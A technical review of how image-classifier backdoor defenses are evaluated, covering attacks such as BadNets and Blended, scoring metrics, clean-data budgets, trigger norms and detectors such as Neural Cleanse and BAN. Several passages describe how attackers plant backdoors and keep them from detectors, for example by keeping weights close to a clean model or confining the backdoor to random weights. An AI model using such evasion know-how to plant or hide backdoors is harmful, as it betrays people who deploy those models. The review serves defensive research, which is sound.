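# Testing Backdoor Defenses with Little Clean Data and Strong Triggers

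## Backdoors, defenses, and how to state the test conditions

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a change that an attacker chose in advance. For example, a classifier with a backdoor may read street signs correctly in every test its buyer runs, but mistake a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it for a speed-limit sign. Researchers began publishing such attacks in 2017, mostly against image classifiers, and many papers on defenses followed.

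Most defenses need some examples that the defender knows to be free of triggers, and many look for a small change to the input that has a large effect on the output. But someone who downloads a trained model may have only a handful of trustworthy images for it, and an attacker can choose a trigger that changes the whole picture. It is hard to tell from published results how much this weakens a given defense, because "few clean images" can mean 2,500 or 10, and a "strong trigger" can change a few pixels completely or every pixel slightly.

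### How a backdoor enters a model

The most studied way to plant a backdoor is through the training data. The attacker adds the trigger to some training images and relabels them as the target class, which is the class that triggered inputs should receive. The model then learns the backdoor through ordinary training. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Some attackers poison only images that already belong to the target class and leave the labels unchanged, so checking the labels by eye reveals no errors.

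In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used what became the standard example of a patch trigger, a small pattern that replaces part of the image. In their simplest experiment, the trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner of a handwritten digit. They tested the attack on all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The backdoor added at most 0.17 percentage points of error on clean digits, and at most 0.09% of triggered digits did not get the label the attacker wanted. They then put stickers about the size of a Post-it note on photographs of American traffic signs. More than 90% of the triggered stop signs were classified as speed-limit signs, while average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without a backdoor.

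The buyer in their scenario tests the model on a validation set that the attacker never sees, and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches a threshold she fixed beforehand. But her validation images carry no trigger, so the test measures only accuracy on clean images, which the attacker took care to preserve.

A blended trigger spreads over the whole image instead. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed a fixed pattern k into each image x according to

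x′ = αk + (1 − α)x

where α, the blending ratio, lies between 0 (no trigger) and 1 (nothing but the pattern). They attacked a face-recognition model that distinguished 1,283 people, with a Hello Kitty cartoon as one pattern and random noise as another. With 115 poisoned images in a training set of around 600,000, the noise pattern sent 97.43% of triggered faces to the target person. Accuracy on clean faces was 97.82%, against 97.83% without poisoning. Later papers call this attack Blended, and it serves alongside BadNets as a standard test case.

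The Blended attack paper and BadNets assume very different attackers. In the Blended attack paper, the attacker knows neither the model nor the training set and can only slip a few examples into someone else's data, as a dishonest member of a data-collection team might. In BadNets, the attacker runs the training and may change the learning rate and batch size or set the weights by hand. An attacker who controls training can also optimize the trigger and the weights together, as several later attacks do. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate defenses, also lists malicious code in the training pipeline as an entry point.

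An attacker can plant a backdoor by editing a model's weights, without poisoned data, or edit them to strengthen a backdoor that poisoning has already planted. Gu and colleagues strengthened an existing backdoor in a traffic-sign network. They found groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present, and increased the weights feeding those neurons by a constant multiplier. They call this multiplier "backdoor strength", but it doesn't measure how much the trigger changes the image. They then retrained the last layers on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. Compared with leaving the weights unchanged, a multiplier of 20 lowered accuracy on triggered Swedish signs from 61.6% to 45.1%, and on clean ones from 74.9% to 68.3%. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes more recent variants, including models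 whose backdoor does not work until a single bit flips in the memory of the machine that runs them, so a defender who inspects the model before deployment sees only normal behavior.

The attack route matters to a defender mainly because it determines what the defender can inspect. If the attacker poisoned a public dataset and the defender trains on it, the defender has the poisoned images. If the attacker delivered a finished model, the defender may never see the training data, in which case a method for finding poisoned images in it is useless.

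### What defenders try to do

Defenses differ in when they act and what they produce. A defender can clean the dataset before training, change the training procedure so that the model does not pick up the backdoor, examine or alter the trained model, or screen each input while the model is in use. What a defense produces determines how it can be scored.

| Task | What the defender examines | Result | Usual scores |
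|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a backdoored model | A trained model, usually with some clean images | A verdict on the model, often with a suspected target class | Share of backdoored models caught, share of clean models wrongly flagged |
| Detecting poisoned samples | A training set, or inputs that reach a running model | A verdict on each example | Share of poisoned examples caught, share of clean examples wrongly flagged |
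| Removing a backdoor | A trained model, usually with some clean images | A changed model | Attack success rate, clean accuracy, robust accuracy |

Some methods do two of these jobs. Neural Cleanse, an early and widely used defense, uses optimization to search for an input change that makes the model assign every image to one class. This procedure is called trigger reconstruction or trigger inversion. Neural Cleanse repeats the search for every class, looks for a class that stands out, and can then retrain the model to ignore that change. A paper that tests only the retraining gives little evidence of how often the method wrongly flags a model that has no backdoor.

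A defender's access to the model also limits which defenses they can use. Abad and colleagues distinguish white-box defenders, who see the weights, the training procedure and the training data, from black-box defenders, who can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Anything in between is gray-box, including the common case of a defender who has the weights but no training data. Removing a backdoor by retraining or pruning requires the weights, while screening incoming inputs sometimes requires only the outputs.

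Backdoor removal uses clean images as training data, and having too few may leave the backdoor in place or reduce the model's accuracy on clean inputs. Detection mostly uses them as a reference for what is normal and to set the alarm threshold. So there is no reason to expect the same minimum number of clean images to be enough for every defense.

### Four scores

Clean accuracy is accuracy on test inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs from non-target classes that the model assigns to the target class.

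The restriction to images from other classes is easy to leave out when defining ASR. Abbasi and colleagues, for instance, define ASR over the whole test set. On a balanced ten-class problem, a tenth of the test images already belong to the target class, so a model with 93% accuracy that ignores the trigger would still show an ASR of at least 9.3%. With 1,283 face classes, including the target class adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. Chen and colleagues also apply a stricter rule than most, counting a prediction only when the model's confidence exceeds 0.85. Small differences in ASR between papers may therefore come from differences in how they calculate it.

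Robust accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true class. When the test excludes target-class images, ASR and robust accuracy add up to at most 100%, and the remainder is the share of triggered inputs assigned to neither the true class nor the target class. Suppose a defense lowers ASR to 10% and robust accuracy is 60%. The attacker has mostly lost control of the output, but the model still misclassifies 40% of triggered images.

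Large triggers make robust accuracy harder to interpret because they can hide the object itself. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, a traffic-sign network with no backdoor scored 90.0% on clean signs but 82.0% on signs with a yellow square stuck on them. A defense that restored a backdoored version of that network to 82% on triggered signs would have undone all of the backdoor's damage. The ceiling for robust accuracy should therefore be a clean model's accuracy on the same triggered images, which falls as the trigger grows.

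Many papers also want a single number. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, introduced the defense effectiveness rate (DER), which rewards a fall in ASR and penalizes a fall in clean accuracy:

DER = (max(0, ASR drop) − max(0, clean-accuracy drop) + 1) / 2

The drops are differences between the model before and after the defense, expressed as fractions. If a defense cuts ASR from 100% to 10% and clean accuracy from 93% to 85%, the ASR drop is 0.90, the accuracy drop is 0.08, and DER is (0.90 − 0.08 + 1)/2 = 0.91. The score runs from 0 to 1, but a defense that changes nothing gets 0.5, so a DER of 0.55 is close to failure. In the results of Zhu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse left one backdoored model unchanged, with accuracy at 93.01% and ASR at 99.06%, and scored 0.50. Against another attack, ASR rose slightly,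 from 98.35% to 98.98%, and the score was still 0.50 because the formula ignores increases.

Two other entries in the same results show that very different outcomes can receive similar DERs. Neural Cleanse reduced ASR for a BadNets attack from 93.79% to 0.90%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.82% to 57.22%, for a DER of 0.79. Plain fine-tuning against the Trojan attack kept accuracy above 92% but left ASR at 35.50%, for a DER of 0.82. The scores differ by only 0.03, although Neural Cleanse left a model that is close to useless and fine-tuning left one that is useful but still dangerous. DER gives a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of ASR, which few people deploying a model would do. It also doesn't include robust accuracy.

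The maximum possible DER also depends on how well the attack worked before the defense. One version of BadNets in these experiments, which shifts every class to the next one, started at an ASR of only 74.42%, so even a perfect defense could not have scored above 0.87 against it. A weak trigger often yields a weak attack, so DER can rise with trigger strength simply because the attack improved. Reporting ASR and clean accuracy before and after the defense, with DER as a supplement, avoids this problem.

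Of these figures, the defender can measure only clean accuracy, because they do not know the trigger. An evaluator can compute ASR over thousands of triggered images, but the defender has to use clean images alone to choose settings and decide when to stop. With 50 images held back for validation and a true accuracy of 93%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 3.6 percentage points, so a loss of three or four points would be hard to notice.

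### Counting the clean data

Papers usually state the defender's clean data as a percentage of the training set, but a count is better. CIFAR-10, the most common test set in this field, has 50,000 small color training images in ten classes, so 5% is 2,500 images, 1% is 500, 0.1% is 50, and one image per class is 10. Zhu and colleagues describe 5% as limited data and go down to 1%. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a shared benchmark of attacks and defenses, also gives its fine-tuning defenses 5%. But 2,500 images is a lot for someone to collect and check by hand.

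The same percentage also means different things on different datasets, as the sizes that Wu and colleagues list make plain:

| Dataset | Training images | Classes | 5% | 1% | 0.1% | Images per class at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 | 2,500 | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 100 | 2,500 | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 39,209 | 43 | 1,960 | 392 | 39 | about 9 |
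| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 | 200 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 5 |

At 0.1%, CIFAR-100 provides 50 images for 100 classes, so at least half the classes have none. For a defense that must learn something about every class, this is a different problem from CIFAR-10, even though the percentage and the number of images are the same.

The clean-data budget should count every trusted, labeled image the defender uses for any purpose. If a method fine-tunes on 500 images and its developers choose the learning rate based on accuracy on 1,000 others, the budget is 1,500. Choosing settings based on ASR is worse, because measuring ASR requires knowledge of the trigger, which no number of clean images could supply.

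The number of images leaves three things unspecified, one of which is where the images came from. Zhu and colleagues draw theirs from the model's own clean training images, whereas Abad and colleagues describe the standard assumption as a holdout set that was not used in training. A network has usually fitted its training images closely, so further training on them produces small errors and small weight changes. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this is why ordinary fine-tuning often fails to remove a backdoor. New images from the same source may change the weights more, and images from a different source, such as another camera, may change them in a way that reduces accuracy. A buyer who never sees the training set can only have these two kinds of images.

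Class balance is another condition to state. "Ten images" can mean one per class or ten drawn at random, and a random draw of ten from CIFAR-10 misses three or four of the ten classes on average. With 50 random images, the chance of missing at least one class is about 5%. Balance therefore matters most at small budgets, where authors are most tempted to report only the total.

It also matters whether the labels are correct and the images are really clean. One wrong label among 2,500 matters little, but one among ten affects a tenth of the data and may be on the only example the defender has for that class. Taking images from the suspect training set is riskier still. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a random draw of 50 images contains five poisoned ones on average, and only about one draw in 200 contains none. At a rate of 1%, about 60% of draws are free of poison, which is still too few to rely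 on. Somebody therefore has to have checked the images. A visible patch is easy to spot, but a faint blend may get through.

### Measuring the trigger

An attack usually has a setting that controls its strength, such as the side length of the patch in BadNets, the ratio α in Blended, or the amplitude in attacks that add a wave pattern. These settings are comparable only within one attack, so deciding whether a 3×3 patch is stronger than a blending ratio of 0.1 requires a common measure.

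The usual common measure is a norm of the change. Write δ = x′ − x for the difference between the triggered and the original image, as a list of numbers with one entry per pixel and color channel. Four norms are in use:

- L0 counts the entries of δ that are not zero. (Strictly it is not a norm, but everyone calls it one.)
- L1 adds up the absolute values of the entries.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, the ordinary Euclidean length.
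- L∞, or L-infinity, is the largest absolute value of any entry.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three channels, for a total of 3,072 values, which can be scaled to run from 0 to 1. A white 3×3 patch on a black background changes 27 of these values by the full amount, 1. A blend could change all 3,072 values by 0.1.

| Trigger | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch, 27 values changed by 1 | 27 | 27 | √27 ≈ 5.2 | 1 |
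| Blend, 3,072 values changed by 0.1 | 3,072 | about 307 | 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5 | 0.1 |

The blend is more than eleven times as large as the patch in L1 norm, but the patch is ten times as large as the blend in L∞ norm, and the two are nearly the same size in L2 norm. Describing a trigger as having "large norm", or a defense as able to find triggers "of bounded norm", is therefore meaningless unless the norm is named. For example, a search limited to changes of at most 0.2 per value covers this blend but excludes the patch, while a search that allows only 50 changed values covers the patch but excludes the blend.

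The norms also grow differently as an attacker strengthens each trigger. Doubling the side of the patch quadruples L0 and L1, doubles L2, and leaves L∞ unchanged. Doubling the blending ratio doubles L1, L2 and L∞ and leaves L0 unchanged. An experiment that "increases trigger strength" in both attacks therefore changes the norms differently in each, so it would not be inconsistent for a defense to respond to one increase and not the other.

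The figures for the blend are upper bounds for α = 0.1, because each value changes by α(k − x), which reaches 0.1 only where the pattern and image are at opposite ends of the scale. If the values of both were spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, the L2 norm would be about 2.3 instead of 5.5. The norm also varies between images at a fixed blend ratio, so an evaluator should report both the ratio and the average norm over the test images. If pixel values are on a 0 to 255 scale, the L1, L2 and L∞ norms are 255 times as large. L0 is sometimes a count of pixels instead of channel values, which would make it 9 instead of 27 for the patch.

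### Strength, poisoning rate and visibility

Trigger strength is easy to confuse with poisoning rate and visibility, which also affect how formidable an attack is. The poisoning rate measures how many training examples carry the trigger, not how much the trigger changes each one. Visibility depends on what a person notices. At a ratio of 0.2, Chen and colleagues could see the Hello Kitty figure as a watermark on the face, but the noise pattern was hard to notice. A trigger with a large norm can therefore be inconspicuous, and a bright 3×3 patch is easy to see despite its tiny L0 norm.

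Strength itself comes in two versions, since an attacker need not use the same trigger in training and at test time. Someone poisoning a dataset wants a faint pattern that will survive inspection. Later, in front of the camera, the same person may prefer a strong one. Chen and colleagues varied the two ratios separately, and their results for the noise pattern show ratio and poisoning acting together:

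| Poisoned images | Ratio in training | ASR at test ratio 0.1 | ASR at test ratio 0.2 | ASR at test ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 0.1 | 3.38% | 38.48% | 68.88% |
| 115 | 0.2 | 1.83% | 53.74% | 97.43% |
| 1,154 | 0.1 | 44.90% | 95.63% | 100% |
| 1,154 | 0.2 | 14.17% | 93.15% | 100% |

Raising the test ratio always increased the attack success rate (ASR), and so did adding poisoned images. Raising the training ratio increased ASR in some settings and reduced it in others. It raised ASR from 69% to 97% with a strong test trigger and 115 poisoned images, but cut it from 45% to 14% with a faint test trigger and 1,154 poisoned images. In the second case, the model had learned from a stronger pattern and responded less often to the weaker one.

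Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, offer an explanation. They hold the test trigger fixed, let the training strength α grow (here α scales a pattern added to the image and is not a blending ratio), and ask how much weight a trained linear classifier puts on the trigger's direction. For the squared loss, and for a trigger unrelated to the real difference between the classes, the answer is approximately

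weight on trigger = Aα / (B + Cα²)

with A, B and C positive and independent of α. The expression rises, peaks at α = √(B/C), and then falls toward zero. Once the trigger is very strong, the poisoned examples are so easy to classify that a small weight suffices, and a small weight does little for a test trigger of modest size. C grows with the poisoning rate, so heavier poisoning moves the peak toward weaker triggers: at low rates, four times as many poisoned examples roughly halve the strength at which the attack works best. This is a clean illustration of why an experiment should not change rate and strength at once.

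The formula also shows that the decline comes from the mismatch between the training trigger's strength and the fixed test trigger's. If the attacker uses the same strength in training and testing, the trigger's contribution to the classifier's output is α times the weight, or Aα²/(B + Cα²), which rises with α until it levels off. The proofs cover linear models on idealized data. Flynn and colleagues also tested a deep network, ResNet-18 (a standard image network), on two CIFAR-10 classes with a 2×2 patch and 5% poisoning. Over 25 runs, ASR again rose and then fell as training strength increased, while clean accuracy increased. This experiment is decent evidence for the pattern but limited evidence for any general figure.

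### Two expectations about strong triggers

A strong trigger should make the defender's work easier, because a large, consistent change to the input should produce a large, consistent change inside the network. Many defenses look for such a change, whether as a cluster of odd training examples or as a few neurons that fire only on triggered images. Wu and colleagues observed that networks generally fit poisoned examples faster when the trigger is stronger, which a defender can see in the training loss. By this reasoning, the hard case is a faint trigger at a low poisoning rate.

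A strong trigger could just as plausibly be harder for some defenses to find. Defenses that reconstruct the trigger search for small changes to the input, as do several that remove backdoors by retraining against a reconstructed trigger. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) describes Neural Cleanse as flagging a class when its reconstructed trigger is much smaller than those of the other classes. If the attacker's trigger is large in the norm that the search penalizes, the target class may not stand out, and if the search has a hard bound, the trigger may lie outside it. However, the optimizer may still find a smaller change that activates the same backdoor, and experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

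Both expectations can be right, either for different defenses or for the same defense over different ranges of trigger strength, but they predict different results. These can be compared when the poisoning rate, clean-data budget and test trigger are stated and the trigger strength is the same in training and testing. Under those conditions, a defense that relies on traces left by the trigger should improve as the trigger's norm grows. A defense that searches for small changes should remain effective until the trigger is too large for its search to find, then get worse. Widening the search should change the norm at which this decline begins.

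## Detecting a backdoored model by reconstructing its trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) detects a backdoor by comparing how much images must change for the model to assign them all to a given class. Making a clean model label every image as a cat requires changing a good part of each image. If the model has a backdoor with "cat" as its target class, adding the trigger is enough. The smallest change that sends all images to the target class is therefore no larger than the trigger, while other classes usually need much larger changes.

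Neural Cleanse misses some large triggers, but for others its search finds a small substitute that works just as well. Later detectors relax or drop the assumption that triggers are small, and a few need almost no clean data.

### The search and the anomaly index

The search describes a candidate trigger by a mask m and a pattern Δ. The mask holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, and the pattern holds a color for each pixel. Applying them to an image x gives

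x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where m is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel, and where m is 0, the pixel stays as it was. A patch trigger has a mask of ones in a small square and zeros elsewhere. A blended trigger has a mask equal to the blending ratio everywhere. For a candidate target class t, an optimizer adjusts m and Δ by gradient descent to minimize

loss(f(x′), t) + λ · ‖m‖₁

over the defender's clean images, where f is the model. The loss is small when the model assigns the changed images to class t. The second term is the L1 norm of the mask (the sum of its entries), which penalizes large changes. If λ is too low, the change comes out larger than necessary, and if it is too high, the change stops working. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images still end up in class t.

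The penalty applies to the mask, not to the difference in pixel values. A 3×3 patch has a mask norm of 9 whatever its color, while a blend at a ratio of 0.1 on a 32×32 image has a mask norm of about 102.

After repeating the search for every class, the defender has one norm per class and must decide whether the smallest is unusually small. Neural Cleanse takes the median of the norms, computes how far each norm lies from it, and takes the median of those distances, known as the median absolute deviation (MAD). The anomaly index of a class is

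index = |norm − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator an estimate of the standard deviation if the norms follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its norm lies below the median.

Suppose a model has ten classes, and the nine clean ones have norms of 60, 65, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80, 85 and 90. The verdict then depends on the norm of the target class:

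| | Target norm 12 | Target norm 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the ten norms | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| MAD | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 1.4826 × MAD | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Distance of the target class from the median | 61.5 | 18.5 |
| Anomaly index | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Verdict | Backdoored | Clean |

At 55, the target class still has the smallest norm of the ten, but Neural Cleanse misses the backdoor because the cutoff is about 51 (73.5 − 2 × 11.1). The cutoff depends on the other nine classes. If the MAD were twice as large and the median the same, it would fall to 29. A single extreme value hardly moves the median or the MAD. With the mean and standard deviation, the norm of 12 would inflate the estimated spread and score only about 2.7 instead of 5.5.

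Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. All the backdoored models had an index above 3, and all the clean ones had an index below 2. The researchers interpret an index above 2 as a probability of more than 95% that the class is an outlier, but this is weaker evidence when a model has many classes. If the norms of untargeted classes followed a normal distribution, about 29 of 1,283 would fall below the cutoff by chance. In a backdoored face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, Neural Cleanse flagged 23 untargeted classes along with the real target. However, it flagged none in the clean version of that model, so the normal distribution is a poor guide to the false-alarm rate. Testing the threshold on models known to be clean gives a better estimate.

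### What the clean images do

The search must find a single mask and pattern that make the model classify every clean image as class t. The objective does not use the true labels, so a wrong label does less harm here than in retraining. The number and variety of the images matter more, because the same change has to work on all of them.

With few images, the change only has to work on those few. With a single image, the search can return an ordinary adversarial perturbation, a small change tailored to that image, and such perturbations exist for nearly every class. Removing images never increases the norm of the smallest sufficient change for any class, because a change that works on all the images also works on any subset of them. The target class's norm is already small because of the trigger, so the norms of the clean classes can decrease more, and the gap should narrow.

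In the example above, if the nine clean norms shrank to a third of their size while the target class stayed at 12, the index would fall from 5.5 to 3.4. If they shrank to a fifth, the index would be 1.2 and Neural Cleanse would miss the backdoor. Having few images could also make the clean norms more variable, which would raise the MAD and lower the index further.

The original experiments don't show at what point a shortage of clean data begins to matter. Wang, Yao and colleagues used the full training set in most of them. They then repeated the detection test with half of each test set and again separated all backdoored models from all clean ones. The smallest half had 325 face images of 65 people, an average of five per person. They tested nothing smaller, so these experiments give good evidence that Neural Cleanse works with a few hundred images, but no evidence that it works with ten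 or fifty.

### Large triggers with small substitutes

Wang, Yao and colleagues enlarged a white square trigger from 4×4 to 16×16 pixels in 32×32 images of German traffic signs (GTSRB). The reconstructed trigger grew with it. Once the original trigger exceeded 14×14 pixels, or 19% of the image, the reconstructed trigger's norm was no longer distinguishable from those of the clean classes, and the index fell below 2. Neural Cleanse could detect squares covering up to 18% of the image on handwritten digits and up to 39% on the face dataset.

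They attribute the difference to the number of classes. A model that tells 1,283 people apart relies on finer distinctions than one that reads ten digits, and making it classify every face as one particular person takes a larger change. The clean norms are therefore higher, so a larger trigger can still stand out. A limit such as "triggers up to 19% of the image" applies only to one dataset and one kind of trigger.

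The size of the attacker's trigger is also only an upper bound on what the search finds. The optimizer looks for the smallest sufficient change, and this can be much smaller than the real trigger:

| Model | Mask norm of the attacker's trigger | Mask norm of the reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST), BadNets | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB), BadNets | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces (YouTube Face), BadNets | 25 | 22.8 |
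| Faces (PubFig), BadNets | 576 | 171 |
| Faces, Trojan attack with a square | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces, Trojan attack with a watermark | 3,598 | 574 |

The Trojan attack optimizes its trigger to excite particular neurons, but many other patterns excite them too. In the two Trojan models, the reconstructed trigger appeared in a different part of the image and looked nothing like the original, yet it activated the backdoor. A large trigger escapes detection only if no small part of it or small substitute activates the backdoor, or if the optimizer fails to find one that does.

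In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran Neural Cleanse on 60 CIFAR-10 models with a Blended backdoor, and it flagged 59 of them. The Blended trigger covered the whole image, but a smaller trigger was evidently enough to activate the backdoor.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which summarizes a US research program on backdoored models, offers a reason why gradient searches succeed so often. The output of a backdoored model tends to change slowly around inputs that carry the trigger. Inputs that only resemble triggered ones therefore also activate the backdoor, which gives the optimizer a wide region of solutions to find. An attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to respond only to a nearly exact trigger.

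### Two early critiques

*On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (Veldanda and Garg, 2020) tested Neural Cleanse on a face-recognition model whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses. The reconstructed triggers differed from the real one in size, shape and color. Retraining the model to ignore the reconstructed trigger lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.98% to 38.09%.

This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks for the trouble with large triggers, which it is often used to illustrate. Veldanda and Garg gave Neural Cleanse the target class and did not report an anomaly index, so their results measure removal, not detection. A lipstick trigger, which covers much less of the face, left an ASR of 28.44% under the same conditions. Wang, Yao and colleagues had also detected square triggers covering 39% of the image on the same face dataset, which is more than sunglasses normally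 cover. Size alone is therefore unlikely to explain the poor reconstruction.

A more telling example is another of Veldanda and Garg's models, whose backdoor worked only when the image contained both a yellow triangle and a red square. Neural Cleanse reduced the ASR only from 99.9% to 99.82%, even with the target class supplied.

Two years later, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, looked for failures with small patch triggers, the kind Neural Cleanse should handle. One failure is that Neural Cleanse passes every two-class model as clean, which follows from its formula. With two classes, the median is the midpoint of the two norms, so both norms are equally far from it. That distance is also the MAD, so the index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67.

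The test works little better with three classes. Suppose the target class has a norm of 12. If the clean classes have norms of 60 and 65, the index is 6.5, but if they have norms of 60 and 90, it is 1.1. The result depends mostly on how close the two clean norms are to each other. Any detector that looks for an outlier class needs enough classes to establish what is normal.

Qiu and colleagues also trained a clean and a backdoored version of four large networks on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, using a trigger that covered 3.5% of the image. Neural Cleanse flagged only the backdoored version in one of the eight pairs, both versions in two, and neither in five. In the deeper networks, the reconstructed trigger looked more like a typical image of the target class than like the real trigger. Qiu and colleagues concluded that Neural Cleanse almost always fails on deep, complicated networks.

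That conclusion is too strong. Qiu and colleagues had one pair of models per setting, and later tests contradict a simple effect of depth. Xu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on DenseNet121, which has more layers than two of the four networks Qiu and colleagues used. The detector flagged 18 of 20 models with a BadNets backdoor and none of 20 clean ones. The architecture matters, so a defender should test the detector on clean and deliberately backdoored models of the same architecture before relying on it.

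Two other detectors from the same period did worse in Qiu and colleagues' tests. Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) raises the activation of one neuron at a time and looks for neurons that push the output toward a single class. It then reconstructs a trigger for each suspicious neuron and flags the model if one of these triggers succeeds on more than 88% of clean images. ABS detected backdoors planted at a 50% poisoning rate but missed those planted at 11%, even though their ASR was above 99%. At the lower rate, the backdoor seems to be spread over many neurons. Qiu and colleagues also hid a backdoor planted at the 50% rate from ABS by keeping every weight within 0.01 of its value in a clean model.

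Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) trains thousands of small clean and backdoored models, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. Its developers reported the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. But deciding whether a single downloaded model is backdoored requires a threshold score, which AUC doesn't provide. When Qiu and colleagues applied the threshold from the training models to new ones, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. In one test, even the AUC fell to nearly 50% when the clean models had trained for eight passes through the data instead of four.

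These critiques concern detectors from 2019 to 2021. Later methods mostly address triggers that a small mask and a fixed pattern cannot represent.

### Detectors that relax the size assumption

*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) replaces the size-based anomaly score with a difference between success rates. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model to remove any backdoor, then searches for a change that sends images to class t in the original model but leaves them correctly classified in the repaired copy. Ordinary adversarial perturbations tend to work on both models, so they don't meet this criterion, but a change that activates a backdoor should work only on the original. Lukas and Kerschbaum call this search calibrated trigger inversion, and it has no penalty on the norm. As printed, their pseudocode subtracts the repaired model's accuracy from the original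 model's rate of target-class predictions, which would give a perfectly reconstructed trigger a score near zero. This step is worth checking against the released code before reimplementing the method.

In Lukas and Kerschbaum's tests, clean data amounting to 1% of CIFAR-10 (500 images) was enough to repair every model, while ImageNet required 2.5%, or about 31,000 images. Detection on CIFAR-10 was better than with Neural Cleanse but still weak, with an AUC of 0.76 for BadNets and between 0.65 and 0.73 for five other attacks. On ImageNet the AUC was 0.95 or higher for four of the six attacks, although these figures rest on very few models. The attacks also poisoned less of the training data than in most other tests. For BadNets, Lukas and Kerschbaum poisoned 50 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with the 10% to 20% that Wang, Yao and colleagues used. With only five poisoned images, the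 ASR was 69% and the AUC 0.56, close to chance. High detection rates measured under heavy poisoning may therefore not hold when few images are poisoned.

The method also depends on the repair removing the backdoor. Lukas and Kerschbaum designed an attack that requires control over training and confines the backdoor to a random subset of the weights. The backdoor survived their repair with an ASR of at least 75%, and the AUC was no higher than 0.66.

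Unicorn keeps the size assumption but applies it in a different space. A color filter changes every pixel and so has a large mask in pixel space, but it may be a small change in some other representation of the image. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, write a triggered image as

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · Δ)

where φ converts an image to the other representation and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the image as it is, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. Two small neural networks stand in for φ and φ⁻¹, and the search trains them along with the mask and pattern. So much freedom could produce a change that fools any model, so they add further constraints. The triggered image must look similar to the original, and a small part of the model's internal activations, 10% by default, must be enough to produce class t whatever the remaining activations are.

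Wang, Mei and colleagues assume access to a small set of correctly labeled clean images. They report that their reconstructed triggers have an average attack success rate of 95.60%. The TrojAI report repeats this figure, but it is not a detection rate. A high attack success rate does not prove that the model has a backdoor, because a flexible enough search can find such a trigger in a clean model too.

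BTI-DBF, a method from 2024, avoids searching class by class. It learns a mask that divides the features in the network's last layer before classification into two groups. The features inside the mask should be enough for correct predictions, and those outside it should lead to wrong ones. It then trains a generator to alter images so that only the features outside the mask change.

Xu and colleagues found a flaw in the first step of BTI-DBF. The objective doesn't limit the mask's size, so the mask can grow to include almost every feature. On a BadNets model, the mask had a norm of 8,054 out of a possible 8,192. The loss on the remaining features was 2.17, close to the 2.30 of a uniform guess among ten classes, so those features carried almost no information. In this form, BTI-DBF detected 5 of 20 BadNets models and none of 20 Blended models. After they added an L1 penalty on the mask, it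 detected 18 of the BadNets models and all 20 Blended models.

Their own detector, BAN, perturbs the model's neurons instead of reconstructing a trigger. It multiplies the weights and biases of each neuron by factors close to 1, chosen to increase the model's errors on clean images as much as possible. The errors scatter over many classes in a clean model but tend to collect in the target class of a backdoored one, because the disturbance activates the backdoor. BAN then learns a feature mask like that of BTI-DBF, with the L1 penalty, and classifies images using only the features outside the mask, which strengthens the effect. It flags the model if the predictions concentrate in one class. Xu and colleagues gave BAN clean images equal to 1% of the training-set size (500 for CIFAR-10), none of which the model had seen in training.

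They compared the detectors on CIFAR-10 with three network architectures and 20 models per setting. Besides BadNets and Blended, the attacks included WaNet, which warps the image slightly, IAD, which makes a different trigger for each input, and BppAttack, which reduces the precision of the colors. The table gives the number of models flagged out of 60, added up over the architectures:

| Models | Neural Cleanse | Unicorn | BTI-DBF with penalty | BAN |
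|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (false alarms) | 0 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| BadNets | 56 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Blended | 59 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| WaNet | 34 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| IAD | 0 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| BppAttack | 9 | 40 | 50 | 58 |

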